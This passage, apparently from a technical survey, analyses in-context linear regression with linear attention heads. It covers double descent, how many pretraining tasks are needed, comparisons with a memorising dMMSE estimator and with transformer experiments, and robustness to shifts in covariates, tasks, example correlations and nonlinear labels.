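If the labels have any noise, the ridgeless error on new tasks goes to infinity with α whenever κ is at most 1 and at most τ. This means that there are no more tasks than dimensions and that each task appears in at least d prompts on average. The condition on prompts per task arises because Γ has only about kd useful entries within the span of the k tasks. If n is smaller than kd, the head can fit every label with those entries alone, and the smallest fit barely uses the tiny features. If n is larger, those entries are not enough for an exact fit, so regression also uses the tiny features to fit the remaining noise. When n equals kd and τ is below 1, the error on pretraining tasks also diverges as prompts get longer, for the same reason as in double descent.

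A milder version occurs even when there are more tasks than dimensions. With κ = 1.2, τ = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the ridgeless error falls from 0.71 at α = 10 to 0.62 at α = 50, then rises slowly towards 0.70. Lu and colleagues computed such minima numerically and found that the best prompt length depends on the noise and the number of tasks in a complicated way.

The divergence also depends on the order in which two limits are taken. If λ goes to zero first and α then goes to infinity, the error in the example with 50 tasks is infinite. If α goes to infinity first, the error is

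1 − κ + ρ + ρκ² / ((τ − κ)(1 − κ))

which is about 0.51. In an infinitely long prompt, the features in the 50 unused dimensions are exactly zero, so any penalty, however small, sets their weights to zero. The head then ignores half of each new task vector, which costs it 1 − κ = 0.5. In a finite prompt, those features are small but not zero, and a sufficiently weak penalty has no effect on them.

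In practice both λ and α are finite, and the outcome depends on how the penalty compares with (1 + ρ)/α, the size of the sampling noise. At α = 1,000 that noise is about 0.001, so λ = 0.01 is strong enough to prevent the increase. Lu and colleagues found that simulations with very small penalties and long prompts follow the diverging curve. They call the divergence a peculiarity of the ridgeless limit and note that letting the penalty scale with some power of α would remove it. They leave open whether there is a good theoretical or practical reason for that choice. The table suggests that even an ordinary fixed penalty is enough over a wide range of prompt lengths.

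### A bound for training on fresh prompts

Wu and colleagues seem to contradict the d² rule. They say the number of tasks needed for effective pretraining does not depend on the dimension, even though their head has d² parameters.

Pretraining is a single pass of stochastic gradient descent in which every prompt has its own Gaussian task vector. The number of prompts, n, is therefore also the number of tasks, and the theorem can't be used to separate their effects. The inputs are Gaussian with any covariance Λ, the labels have Gaussian noise, and all prompts have ℓ examples. In the simplest version, training starts from zero, and the initial step size γ must be below a limit that depends on the variances of the features.

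The theorem bounds the expected excess over the best possible linear head, not over the label noise. Apart from a term that shrinks exponentially during training, the bound is, up to a constant factor,

(tr Λ + ρ) · D_eff · (log n)/n

where D_eff is an effective dimension:

D_eff  =  sum over i and j of min(1, (γ λᵢ ωⱼ n / log n)²)

Here λᵢ is the variance of the inputs along their i-th principal direction, and ωⱼ is the variance of b along the j-th. Each pair (i, j) corresponds to one entry of Γ, whose feature has variance λᵢωⱼ. If that variance is large enough for training to learn the entry in the available steps, the entry counts as a full unknown. If it is very small, the entry stays near zero during training and picks up little noise, so it adds almost nothing to the sum.

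For inputs with the same variance in every direction, all d² entries eventually count in full. Wu and colleagues give this as the worst case, with a bound of order d²/n up to logarithms. In the exact formula for the ridgeless head, the excess error over the best head at large τ is the best head's error times 1/(τ − 1), which is roughly d²/n. For isotropic inputs, the data requirement is therefore the same under both theories.

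One of their examples comes very close to the set-up of Lu and colleagues. The inputs have variance 1/d in each of d directions, prompts have at most d examples, and the noise is as strong as the signal. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

```
ℓ/d + n/d²      for n below d²
d²/n            for n above d²
```

For prompts much shorter than d, this bound is already small when n is far below d², but the head still predicts poorly. Even the best linear head barely improves on always answering 0 for such prompts, so an untrained head is already close to the best one. The bound also stays finite at n = d², whereas the ridgeless error on a fixed dataset goes to infinity there. This supports the expectation that a single pass over fresh prompts won't produce the double-descent peak.

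The bounds that don't depend on d are for inputs whose variance falls off quickly across directions. If the variance along the i-th direction is proportional to 1/i², the first ten directions contain about 94% of the total variance, and increasing d from 100 to 1,000 adds 900 directions but less than 1% more variance. Because only about ten directions have noticeable variance, only around a hundred entries of Γ matter much, whatever d is. For this spectrum, the bound falls roughly like 1/√n once n is very large compared with ℓ. With isotropic inputs, ten of 100 directions contain only 10% of the variance, so the head has to learn about all 100.

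The required number of tasks can still be large even when it does not depend on d. For variances that fall off as a power of i or exponentially, the stated bounds assume that n/log n is much larger than ℓ³. With prompts of 100 examples, that means well over a million tasks, although Γ has only 10,000 entries when d = 100. If prompts also grew in proportion to d, as they do in the limit of Lu and colleagues, the assumption would require more than d³ tasks. The bounds are therefore independent of d only if the prompt length is fixed. These are sufficient conditions, so fewer tasks may well be enough.

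## How many different tasks pretraining must contain

A set of 20,000 pretraining prompts can contain 20,000 different task vectors or only 50. Bai and Huang give every prompt its own task, as Wu and colleagues do, so their "task diversity" is just the number of prompts. Lu and colleagues can vary the number of tasks, k, while keeping the number of prompts, n, fixed.

They test the trained head in two ways. The new-task error is its mean squared error on prompts whose task vector is newly drawn from the Gaussian distribution. The seen-task error is its mean squared error on new prompts whose task vector is one of the k from pretraining. Both tests use new examples, so stored answers don't help, but stored information about the task vectors can help with the seen-task prompts. The difference between the two errors, called the gap, measures how much a predictor relies on the particular tasks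 it was trained on.

The in-prompt ridge estimator has no gap between its average error on the k pretraining tasks and on new ones, because it uses only the examples in the prompt and both sets of tasks come from the same Gaussian distribution. A small gap doesn't imply good predictions, though. A predictor that always outputs 0 and the untrained head with Γ equal to the identity also have no gap.

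### The transition at k = d

When prompts are very long and pretraining data are more plentiful still, the gap of the linear head approaches

```
1 − k/d     for k below d
0           for k above d
```

With d = 100 and k = 50, the error on seen tasks falls to the noise level, but the head loses half of the signal on new tasks. Pretraining on another 50 tasks would remove this difference.

The reason lies in the form of Γ, which keeps only a fraction r/(r + ν₀) of the task vector along a direction where the pretraining tasks have variance r. The cost of losing the rest is the square of the lost fraction, ν₀/(r + ν₀), times the variance of the tasks in the test, which is 1 for new tasks and r for seen ones. The measurement noise that gets through is the same in both tests. With unlimited pretraining prompts and no penalty, the gap is therefore the average over all d directions of

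(1 − r) · (ν₀/(r + ν₀))²

With 50 tasks in 100 dimensions, r is zero in half of the directions, and the expression equals 1 there at any prompt length. In the other half, the expression goes to zero as prompts get longer and ν₀ goes to zero. In that limit, the average over all directions is 50/100.

The next table gives the gap for d = 100 and ρ = 0.01, calculated from Lu and colleagues' formulas for unlimited pretraining prompts and no penalty.

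| Distinct tasks k | 10 examples per dimension | 100 examples per dimension | Infinitely long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.023 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.00003 | 0 |

The curve has a sharp corner at k = d only in the limit of long prompts. With finite prompts it is smooth, because 100 random vectors in 100 dimensions leave some directions with very little variance, and the head largely discards those too. At k = d the gap is roughly half the square root of ν₀, so halving the gap takes prompts four times as long.

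When k is much larger than d, the gap is proportional to 1/κ, or d/k, with a constant that depends on α, τ and ρ. With ten examples per dimension, ρ = 0.01 and 20,000 pretraining prompts, the gap is about 0.1/κ. For a thousand tasks, that gap makes up about 0.01 of the new-task error of 0.21. Most of the error then comes from having too few prompts, so more tasks would hardly help.

The limit also needs a more exact statement, because "plentiful" data means plentiful relative to the prompt length. Lu and colleagues let α and τ go to infinity together with a fixed ratio. For k below d, the gap is then

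(1 − κ) · (1 + (ρ/(1 + ρ)) · (α/τ))

If prompts get longer while the number of prompts stays fixed, α/τ grows without limit, which is the divergence described in the previous section. (The published formula inverts this ratio to τ/α, but the paper's general formula for the new-task error gives α/τ.) Letey states the special case α/τ = 1. With ρ = 0.01 and α = 5τ, the proportion Lu and colleagues used in their simulations, the factor adds only about 5% to 1 − κ.

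More tasks make the head worse on the tasks it has seen. With ten examples per dimension and unlimited prompts, its error on seen tasks is 0.056 for 50 tasks and 0.102 for an unlimited number. A head trained on 50 tasks can discard half the dimensions, along with the sampling noise in them, but this is safe only if it is tested on those same tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a related model, where labels are a possibly nonlinear function of w·x. Its experiments used 24-dimensional inputs, 1.2 million prompts and between 24 and 192 tasks. More tasks narrowed the gap between accuracy on pretraining tasks and accuracy on new ones for both learners. The kernel learner, which uses fixed features, lost accuracy on its pretraining tasks, whereas the feature learner mainly improved on new ones.

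### A predictor that only knows its pretraining tasks

For comparison, Lu and colleagues use a predictor that memorises perfectly. The discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE, has a list of the k pretraining task vectors and assumes that every prompt uses one of them. It gives task vector wⱼ a weight proportional to

exp( −(1/2ρ) · sum of (yᵢ − wⱼ·xᵢ)² )

where the sum runs over the examples in the prompt. After scaling the weights to add up to one, it averages the k task vectors and takes the product with the query input. If the assumption is true, no other predictor has a lower average error.

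Suppose the list contains only the tasks (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the prompt is the four-example one from earlier sections, with task vector (2, −1) and labels 2, −1, 1 and 3. The squared errors total 6 for (1, 0) and 24 for (0, 1). With ρ = 0.25, the first task gets nearly all the weight, and the estimator predicts 3 for the query (3, 1), where the right answer is 5. More examples can't help, because a weighted average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) always lies on the segment between them, which doesn't include (2, −1). The linear head from the pretraining section was fitted to just these two tasks, yet it predicts 5.

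On seen tasks, the memoriser predicts better than the linear head. In 100 dimensions with 50 tasks, ten examples per dimension and ρ = 0.01, it identifies the right task almost with certainty, so its error is 0.01, the noise level. The linear head's error is 0.056, which is higher even than the 0.011 of in-prompt ridge regression, a method that uses no information from the pretraining tasks.

On a new task with a long prompt, dMMSE picks the nearest task vector on its list, so its gap is the average squared distance to that vector, divided by d. In high dimensions even the nearest vector is usually far away, because random vectors are almost perpendicular. For d = 100 the gap is about 1.55 with 50 tasks and 1.36 with 1,000. Always predicting 0 would give a gap of only 1, and dMMSE needs about ten million tasks to match that.

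Lu and colleagues show that for very large k, dMMSE's gap falls like k^(−2/(d − 1)), so halving it takes 2^((d − 1)/2) times as many tasks. When d = 100, that is about 8 × 10¹⁴ times as many, and reducing the gap to 0.1 would take roughly 10⁵¹ tasks. The linear head's gap is below 0.1 with 100 tasks if prompts have 100 examples per dimension. The dMMSE calculation assumes infinitely long prompts, but Lu and colleagues expect a similar rate at finite lengths. In their simulations at d = 100, dMMSE's gap also fell very slowly.

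### The experiment behind the theory

Lu and colleagues set out to explain an experiment in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). The experiment used full transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, and the main model had eight layers. Inputs had eight dimensions, prompts had up to 16 examples, and the label noise had variance 0.25, about 3% of the signal's variance. Each model trained on roughly 128 million prompts. Every prompt had fresh inputs and noise, but its task vector came from a fixed list.

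With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the transformer behaved like dMMSE. It was close to optimal on seen tasks and poor on new ones. With more pretraining tasks, it began to outperform dMMSE on new tasks and eventually came close to ridge regression. The researchers also tested tasks halfway between two pretraining tasks. On these, the transformer did no better than dMMSE with 32 pretraining tasks, better than dMMSE but worse than ridge with 1,024, and as well as ridge with 32,768.

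To locate a threshold, Raventós and colleagues kept the list of tasks fixed and increased the number of prompts. With up to 16,384 tasks, more prompts made the transformer more specialised to those tasks. With 32,768 tasks, more prompts instead moved its predictions closer to ridge regression. They therefore put the threshold between these two numbers.

Above the threshold, the transformer moved towards ridge regression, which is surprising because dMMSE has the lowest possible pretraining loss for any finite list of tasks. Too little training could have produced the same pattern, so the researchers trained a smaller, four-layer model for four times as long. Its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

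The shift from memorising to generalising also occurs in other set-ups. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it consistently across several kinds of task, including linear regression and a problem about drawing balls from urns.

### Why transformers needed so many more tasks

In the theory, the transition occurs at one task per dimension. In the main experiment of Raventós and colleagues, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks per dimension, so the linear head does not reproduce their result quantitatively.

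The scaling with dimension fits the theory better. In a larger transformer, the threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks for inputs of 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. That is about 2,048 tasks per dimension, which agrees with the theory's claim that k should grow in proportion to d. Three rough values are limited evidence for linear growth, but they rule out the exponential growth that dMMSE would need.

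The results differ partly because the papers define the threshold differently. Lu and colleagues use the point where the gap closes, while Raventós and colleagues use the point where extra data stops favouring memorisation. Their transformer had already begun to depart from dMMSE at 64 tasks, or eight per dimension. Lu and colleagues also found that the gap closes near one task per dimension in a small softmax transformer, so full transformers do not always need thousands.

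The more basic reason is that a single linear head cannot implement dMMSE. For given inputs, its label–input term is linear in the labels, so if the head predicts correctly for the task vectors w₁ and w₂, it also predicts correctly for every linear combination of them. It can therefore specialise in a subspace of tasks, but not in a finite set of separate tasks within it. Once it predicts correctly for d linearly independent tasks, it does so for all tasks, and the only thing left to memorise is the average task.

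The linear head memorises by discarding directions that the pretraining tasks never used, whereas a transformer can memorise by recognising which of those tasks a prompt comes from. Recognising the task still helps when there are many more than d tasks. In eight dimensions, eight tasks leave the linear head no unused directions, but a transformer can lower its loss by telling thousands of tasks apart.

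It is less clear what eventually stops a transformer from memorising. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) distinguishes two thresholds in the number of tasks. The first concerns speed, because memorisation takes longer with more tasks while the general method develops at about the same pace. The second probably concerns capacity, because a network of limited size can store and retrieve only so many task vectors.

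Some of the results of Raventós and colleagues suggest that the threshold depends on the model's capacity. Their smaller model had a lower threshold, which rose when they made the model deeper or wider, but widening the main model had no effect. Weight decay also lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. They also compared the transformer with a version of dMMSE that replaces each stored task with a narrow Gaussian around it, as a model with imprecise memory might. Even with the best Gaussian width, this estimator did worse than the transformer on new tasks, so imprecise storage alone does not explain the transformer's success.

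### Tasks that share a subspace

If pretraining needs as many tasks as there are dimensions for them to span, it should need fewer when the tasks vary in fewer dimensions. Takanami and colleagues confirmed this in October 2025 for task vectors confined to a random subspace of dimension p and scaled up to keep the variance of the labels unchanged.

In the limit of long pretraining prompts, no label noise and more than d² pretraining prompts, the gap between seen tasks and new tasks from the same subspace is

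```
(1 − k/p) · (1 + κ/(τ − 1))     for k below p
0                               for k above p
```

When all tasks lie in a p-dimensional subspace, the transition moves from k = d to k = p. For example, 20 tasks are enough if the subspace has 20 dimensions, even when the inputs have 1,000. The subspace doesn't have to be specified in advance, because the head learns to project its estimate onto the directions that the pretraining tasks span.

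The table shows their formulas for d = 100, k = 50, unlimited pretraining prompts, and four examples per dimension in use. The last column is for new tasks that can point in any direction.

| Subspace dimension p | Seen tasks | New tasks in the subspace | New tasks in any direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.925 |
| 25 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.813 |
| 50 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 75 | 0.125 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
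| 100 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Below p = 50, shrinking the subspace makes the head more accurate on tasks inside it and less accurate on tasks outside it. Above p = 50, the number of tasks limits the head to learning 50 directions whatever p is, so two of the three columns stop changing. Takanami and colleagues suggest aiming for p close to k as a compromise. That is sensible when it is uncertain which tasks the head will be used on, but a smaller p is better if they are known to stay in the subspace.

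The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but the results agree well with simulations in a few dozen dimensions.

They also found that the noise in finite pretraining prompts can help. In one experiment they replaced b, the average product of label and input, with the true task vector, as if each pretraining prompt were infinitely long. Without a penalty, gradient descent then never changes the weights for directions outside the subspace, so they keep their random starting values. Test prompts are finite, so b contains some noise in those directions, and the random weights pass it on to the prediction. When the pretraining prompts are also finite, the same kind of noise pushes these weights towards zero during training, acting like a ridge penalty with strength proportional to 1/α. In the experiment, heads trained on finite prompts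 predicted new tasks from the subspace better than the head trained on the true task vectors.

Pretraining tasks can also come from several subspaces. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that linear attention trained on these tasks can, given long enough prompts, solve any task in the subspaces' combined span, including tasks that lie in none of the individual subspaces. The reasoning is the same as for the sum w₁ + w₂ above.

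The choice of subspaces also affects training speed. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the initial plateau in the training loss was shorter when tasks came from two overlapping subspaces than when they were drawn from the subspaces' whole span. This held for both linear attention and a GPT-2 model. In their analysis of linear attention, the head learns the shared directions during the plateau and the others quickly afterwards.

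Full transformers can fail on new tasks even when their pretraining tasks span the whole space. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes transformers trained on task vectors from a cap of a sphere, meaning all directions within a certain angle of a central one. Even a narrow cap spans the whole space, but the transformers solved tasks on the opposite side of the sphere only when the angle reached about 120 degrees. This threshold was almost the same in every dimension tested.

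## Prompts that differ from those seen in pretraining

After pretraining, Γ stays fixed, and every prediction comes from the same formula:

ŷ = qᵀ Γ b

Here q is the query input and b is the average of label times input over the prompt's examples. After unlimited pretraining on long prompts whose inputs have covariance Λ, Γ is close to Λ⁻¹. Whether the head predicts well on an unfamiliar prompt therefore depends on how the prompt's differences from the pretraining prompts affect q and b.

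### Inputs with a different covariance

A change in the distribution of the inputs is called covariate shift. Suppose the inputs now have covariance Λ′. In a long prompt b is then close to Λ′w, and the prediction is close to

ŷ ≈ qᵀ Λ⁻¹ Λ′ w

When the covariance of the prompt's inputs, Λ′, differs from the pretraining covariance, Λ, the two no longer cancel in the prediction. If every input becomes c times as large, Λ′ is c²Λ and the prediction is c² times the right answer. Doubling the inputs, for example, makes the prediction four times the right answer. One factor of two comes from the example inputs in b and the other from their labels, which also double. Doubling the query adds no further error because it doubles the right answer too.

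When the inputs are c times their usual size, the head's squared error is (c² − 1)² times the variance of the labels. Always answering 0 gives an error equal to that variance, so the head does worse than this baseline once c exceeds about 1.41. For doubled inputs, its error is nine times the baseline's.

Least squares does not have this problem, because it inverts the covariance of the prompt's own inputs. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett point out that the transformers trained by Garg and colleagues also failed on rescaled inputs, even though their predictions closely matched least squares on prompts like those seen in pretraining. A close match on such prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model runs the same algorithm.

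### Pretraining on many input distributions

Both the linear head and those transformers were pretrained on only one input distribution. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett tested whether more variety would help by giving each pretraining prompt its own diagonal covariance matrix with random entries. They proved that gradient flow still reaches a global minimum, but the head at that minimum fails too.

A single direction is enough to show why. Suppose the inputs vary along it with variance λ, which changes from prompt to prompt, and Γ has the entry g there. In a long prompt the head multiplies the task vector's component by gλ, so its squared error is proportional to λ(1 − gλ)². The average over prompts is smallest at

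g = E[λ²] / E[λ³]

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett take λ from an exponential distribution with mean 1, for which E[λ²] = 2 and E[λ³] = 6, so g is 1/3. The head is then exactly right in directions where λ is 3. It predicts a third of the correct value where λ is 1 and twice the correct value where λ is 6.

The next table gives the errors for very long prompts as multiples of the label variance. The test covariances are random in the same way, with all variances multiplied by a constant.

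| Variances multiplied by | Head pretrained on identity covariance | Head pretrained on random covariances | Always answering 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 4 | 81 | 6.3 | 1 |
| 9 | 451 | 43 | 1 |

Varied pretraining helps a great deal, but the prediction error is still a third of the label variance even when the test covariances come from the pretraining distribution. More data or longer prompts cannot reduce this error, because the head uses the same Γ for every prompt and the right preconditioner differs between prompts.

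Zhang, Frei and Bartlett ran the same comparison on transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, using 20-dimensional inputs. A transformer trained only on identity covariance did well on random covariances at the original scale but failed when the variances were four or nine times as large. Training on random covariances improved predictions at the larger scales, but at nine times they still did not match least squares. The nonlinear model therefore adapts better than the linear head, but only within a limited range. Stacking linear layers also helps. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) found in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* that deep linear attention can learn a more general form of gradient descent if the covariances rotate randomly from prompt to prompt.

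### A different query or number of examples

The vector b does not depend on the query, so the head's estimate of the task vector, Γb, depends only on the examples. If that estimate is close to w, the prediction is close to w·q whatever distribution the query q comes from.

When the estimate is poor, the error depends on the query. In the four-dimensional experiment described earlier, predictions are on average 26% too small for queries along the direction with the least input variance, but only 10% too small along the direction with the most. If the query is perpendicular to every example in the prompt and inputs are isotropic, the head predicts 0, as the transformers of Garg and colleagues did. This is the best possible prediction for isotropic Gaussian tasks, because the examples contain no information about the component of w along the query.

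The number of examples has two separate effects. Let N be the number in each pretraining prompt and M the number in use. For isotropic inputs without label noise, the error as a fraction of the label variance is

( (d + 1)/(N + d + 1) )²  +  ( (d + 1)/M ) · ( N/(N + d + 1) )²

The left-hand term comes from the shrinkage the head learned in pretraining. This shrinkage lowers the estimate by a fraction of order 1/N, so it adds an error of order 1/N². The other term comes from the sampling noise in b and falls as 1/M. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove the same rate, 1/M + 1/N², for inputs with any covariance.

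For d = 20, the formula gives these errors:

| Pretraining length N | M = 20 | M = 200 | M unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.095 | 0.009 |

The left-hand column shows that longer pretraining prompts are not always better, although the rate could suggest they are. A head pretrained on prompts of 200 examples shrinks its estimate too little when the prompt has only 20.

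Adding examples to the prompt at test time always lowers this head's error. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues note that the test length appears in their high-dimensional formula only as a divisor of the sampling noise. This holds for any Γ, including one fitted to scarce data. The increases in error described earlier came from longer prompts in pretraining, which changed Γ.

Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues (2026), in *In-context classification*, find the same pattern when the labels are 0 or 1 and a sigmoid turns the head's output into a probability. One part of the noise in the output shrinks as the test prompt gets longer, and another part, caused by random deviations in Γ, does not. They prove that longer test prompts always lower both the cross-entropy loss and the classification error rate. They attribute this to the averaging that linear attention does, and leave open whether it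 also holds for other architectures.

The error of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett's GPT-2 models rose sharply once prompts became longer than those in training. The researchers suspect that the position encodings, learned vectors that mark each place in the sequence, are the cause. Training never updates the encodings for places beyond the longest training prompt, so the model has to use their random starting values. The linear head has no position encodings, so it avoids this problem.

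### Tasks from a different distribution

Given a long prompt, a head with Γ = Λ⁻¹ predicts correctly for any task vector, even one of unusual size or direction, so Zhang, Frei and Bartlett conclude that the head tolerates task shifts easily. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues show how this changes when prompts and pretraining data are finite and tasks vary more in some directions than in others.

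They draw pretraining tasks from a Gaussian distribution with covariance C_train and test tasks from one with covariance C_test, while the inputs stay isotropic with variance 1/d. For a fixed Γ, the error on new tasks in high dimensions can be written as

```
error  =  ρ
        + ((c + ρ)/α_test) · tr(ΓΓᵀ)/d
        + tr( (I − Γ) C_test (I − Γ)ᵀ )/d
```

where c is the average variance of the test tasks over all directions and α_test is the number of test examples per dimension. As before, Γ stands for the first d columns. The middle line is sampling noise, and it depends on the size of the test tasks but not on their directions. The last line is the part of the task vector that the head fails to recover. It is large when test tasks point in directions that Γ suppresses.

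For more than d² pretraining prompts and no penalty, the average learned matrix is R(R + ν₀I)⁻¹, where R is the average of wwᵀ over the pretraining tasks. If c is 1 in pretraining, ν₀ is again (1 + ρ)/α. Substituting this matrix and adding the effect of Γ's random deviations turns the last line into tr(C_test J)/d, with

J  =  ν₀² (R + ν₀I)⁻²  +  (E_seen/τ) · (R + ν₀I)⁻¹

where E_seen is the seen-task error. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues call tr(C_test J)/d the misalignment error. Along a direction where the pretraining tasks have variance r, the first part of J is the square of the lost fraction, ν₀/(r + ν₀). The second part comes from having a limited number of prompts, and it too is larger where r is small, because regression estimates a weight less precisely when its feature varies little. Since R depends on which k tasks happened to be drawn, the full theory replaces it with a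 deterministic equivalent that needs only C_train and κ.

Suppose the pretraining tasks have variance 1.8 in half of the directions and 0.2 in the other half. The table gives the errors when tasks and pretraining prompts are unlimited, there are two examples per dimension, and ρ = 0.01.

| Test variance in the two halves | Head pretrained on variances 1.8 and 0.2 | Head pretrained on equal variances |
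|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 and 1.8 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The specialised head is better on its own distribution and much worse on the reversed one. It does best on tasks that are even more concentrated than those in its pretraining. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues prove in general that, for τ above 1 and a fixed total variance, the error is lowest when every test task lies along the strongest pretraining direction. The proof relies on J having its smallest eigenvalues where C_train has its largest. Below τ = 1, they have only numerical evidence for this ordering of the eigenvalues.

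The misalignment measure based on J was a better guide to the error than the simpler tr(C_test C_train⁻¹)/d, both in the researchers' calculations for the linear head and in their tests on a softmax transformer. Both measures penalise test variance in weak pretraining directions, but the simpler one gives a direction with pretraining variance 0.001 ten times the penalty of one with 0.01. With two examples per dimension, the head loses nearly the whole signal in both directions, and J is almost the same for them.

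### When more tasks, or the right tasks, do harm

Adding pretraining tasks usually improves predictions on new tasks, but it can worsen them if the new tasks are badly aligned with the pretraining distribution. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues simulated a linear attention head in 120 dimensions, with pretraining variances that fell evenly from the first direction to the last. On tasks from the pretraining distribution, the error fell as the number of pretraining tasks, k, grew. On less well-aligned tasks, the error could fall and then rise, or rise throughout.

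The middle line of the error formula helps to explain this. If the pretraining tasks use only half of the directions and the test tasks use only the other half, the head recovers nothing of the test tasks, however many tasks it was pretrained on. With very few tasks, Γ is close to zero, and the head does about as well as always answering 0, with an error of 1.01 when ρ = 0.01. With more tasks, Γ passes on more of the measurement in the learned directions, which is pure noise on the test prompts. With two examples per dimension and unlimited tasks and prompts, the error reaches 1.17.

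When tasks are scarce, pretraining on the same distribution as the test tasks can be the wrong choice. Suppose the test tasks have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 in the two halves, as before. The next table compares pretraining on that distribution with pretraining on tasks confined to the stronger half, where they have variance 2. The errors follow from the general formula for unlimited prompts, with two examples per dimension and ρ = 0.01.

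| Distinct pretraining tasks | Pretrained on the test distribution | Pretrained on the stronger half only |
|---|---|---|
| d/4 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| d | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 4d | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| unlimited | 0.28 | 0.31 |

When pretraining tasks come from the test distribution, some of them teach the head about directions that contribute little. With few tasks, it is better to learn the more important half of the directions well. Once there are enough tasks to learn both halves, leaving out the weaker half becomes a disadvantage.

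Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found the same reversal with power laws. In their example, d is 100, prompts have one example per dimension, and the number of pretraining prompts is 4d². The variance of the test tasks along the i-th direction is proportional to i^(−0.9). With few pretraining tasks, pretraining on a steeper power law than this markedly lowered the error on the test tasks. If the law was too steep, the error rose again because the pretraining tasks covered too few directions. The advantage faded as the number of pretraining tasks grew.

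This result concerns which tasks to choose when their number is fixed. It also requires knowing which directions matter in the test. If the designer guesses them wrongly, the specialised head has nearly twice the error of the general one, as the bottom row of the earlier table shows.

### Examples that depend on one another

The theory so far takes each example in a prompt to be independent of the others, which is rarely true of text or measurements over time. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, keep each input's own distribution unchanged but let inputs at different positions correlate. If the query remains independent, the effect is the same as having fewer examples:

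ℓ_eff  =  ℓ · (1 + ρ)/(φ + ρ)

Here φ is the sum of an example's squared correlations with all the examples in the prompt, including itself, averaged over the examples. For independent examples φ is 1 and ℓ_eff equals ℓ.

The formula follows from the noise in b. When the head estimates one component of w, the other components act as noise of variance 1 in each label. That noise enters b multiplied by an input, and both factors have the same correlation between two positions, so their product has the squared correlation. This makes the variance of that noise in the average φ times what it would be for independent examples. The label noise ρ is independent across examples, so its contribution is unchanged. The total is therefore ν₀ = (φ + ρ)/α instead of (1 + ρ)/α.

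The experiments used prompts of 128 examples with 32-dimensional inputs and ρ = 0.01. If the correlation falls by a factor of e every five positions, φ is about 5.1 and the 128 examples are equivalent to about 25 independent ones. The best head's error then rises from 0.21 to 0.57.

The formula assumes that pretraining prompts have the same correlations as the test prompts. A head pretrained on independent examples shrinks its estimate too little for correlated ones, and its error in this case would be 0.86. Without noise, least squares would still recover w exactly from the 128 examples, since correlated inputs can span all 32 dimensions.

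A query that correlates with the examples lowers the error. If the query repeats an example, for instance, that example gets a large weight in the prediction, and its label is the right answer. With one noiseless example per dimension, this repetition lowers the error of a head pretrained on ordinary prompts from 0.5 to 0.25. In experiments by Letey and colleagues, where the query correlated most with the examples just before it, the reduction in error was fairly small for linear attention and much larger for softmax attention.

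The theory fails when correlations extend over a fixed fraction of the prompt. The derivation assumes that the overall size of the features is nearly the same in every prompt, but with such correlations it varies between prompts however large d becomes. For example, if all inputs in a prompt were identical, b would depend heavily on that input, even in a long prompt.

### Labels that are not linear

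The head can also face labels that no linear function of the inputs produces. In a long prompt, b approaches E[yx] whatever the relation between x and y, so the prediction approaches

ŷ ≈ qᵀ Λ⁻¹ E[yx]

With unlimited data, least squares would find the vector Λ⁻¹E[yx]. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett use this to prove that a head pretrained only on linear tasks predicts the new labels almost as well as the best linear predictor, provided the inputs keep the same covariance. The additional error is again of order 1/M + 1/N².

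In October 2026, Letey, Lu and colleagues worked out what happens when the pretraining tasks are nonlinear as well and the data are finite. Their labels are y = f(w·x) + noise, where w·x is close to a standard Gaussian variable z in high dimensions. Any such function splits into

f(z)  =  a₁z + remainder,    with a₁ = E[z f(z)]

and the remainder is uncorrelated with z. They obtain this split from an expansion in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian. Only the linear term contributes to the average of b, which points along a₁w. The averages that determine the ridge solution are then the same as for a linear task with vector a₁w and with the remainder's mean square added to the noise variance ρ. The error formulas for linear tasks therefore carry over with these substitutions.

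| Function f(z) | a₁² | Mean square of the remainder | Equivalent noise-to-signal ratio at ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| sin z | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| z³ | 9 | 6 | 0.67 |
| z² | 0 | 3 | no signal |

With sine labels, the head behaves as it would on a linear task with twenty times the noise. For z², it has nothing left to learn, which is the extreme case from the discussion of double descent.

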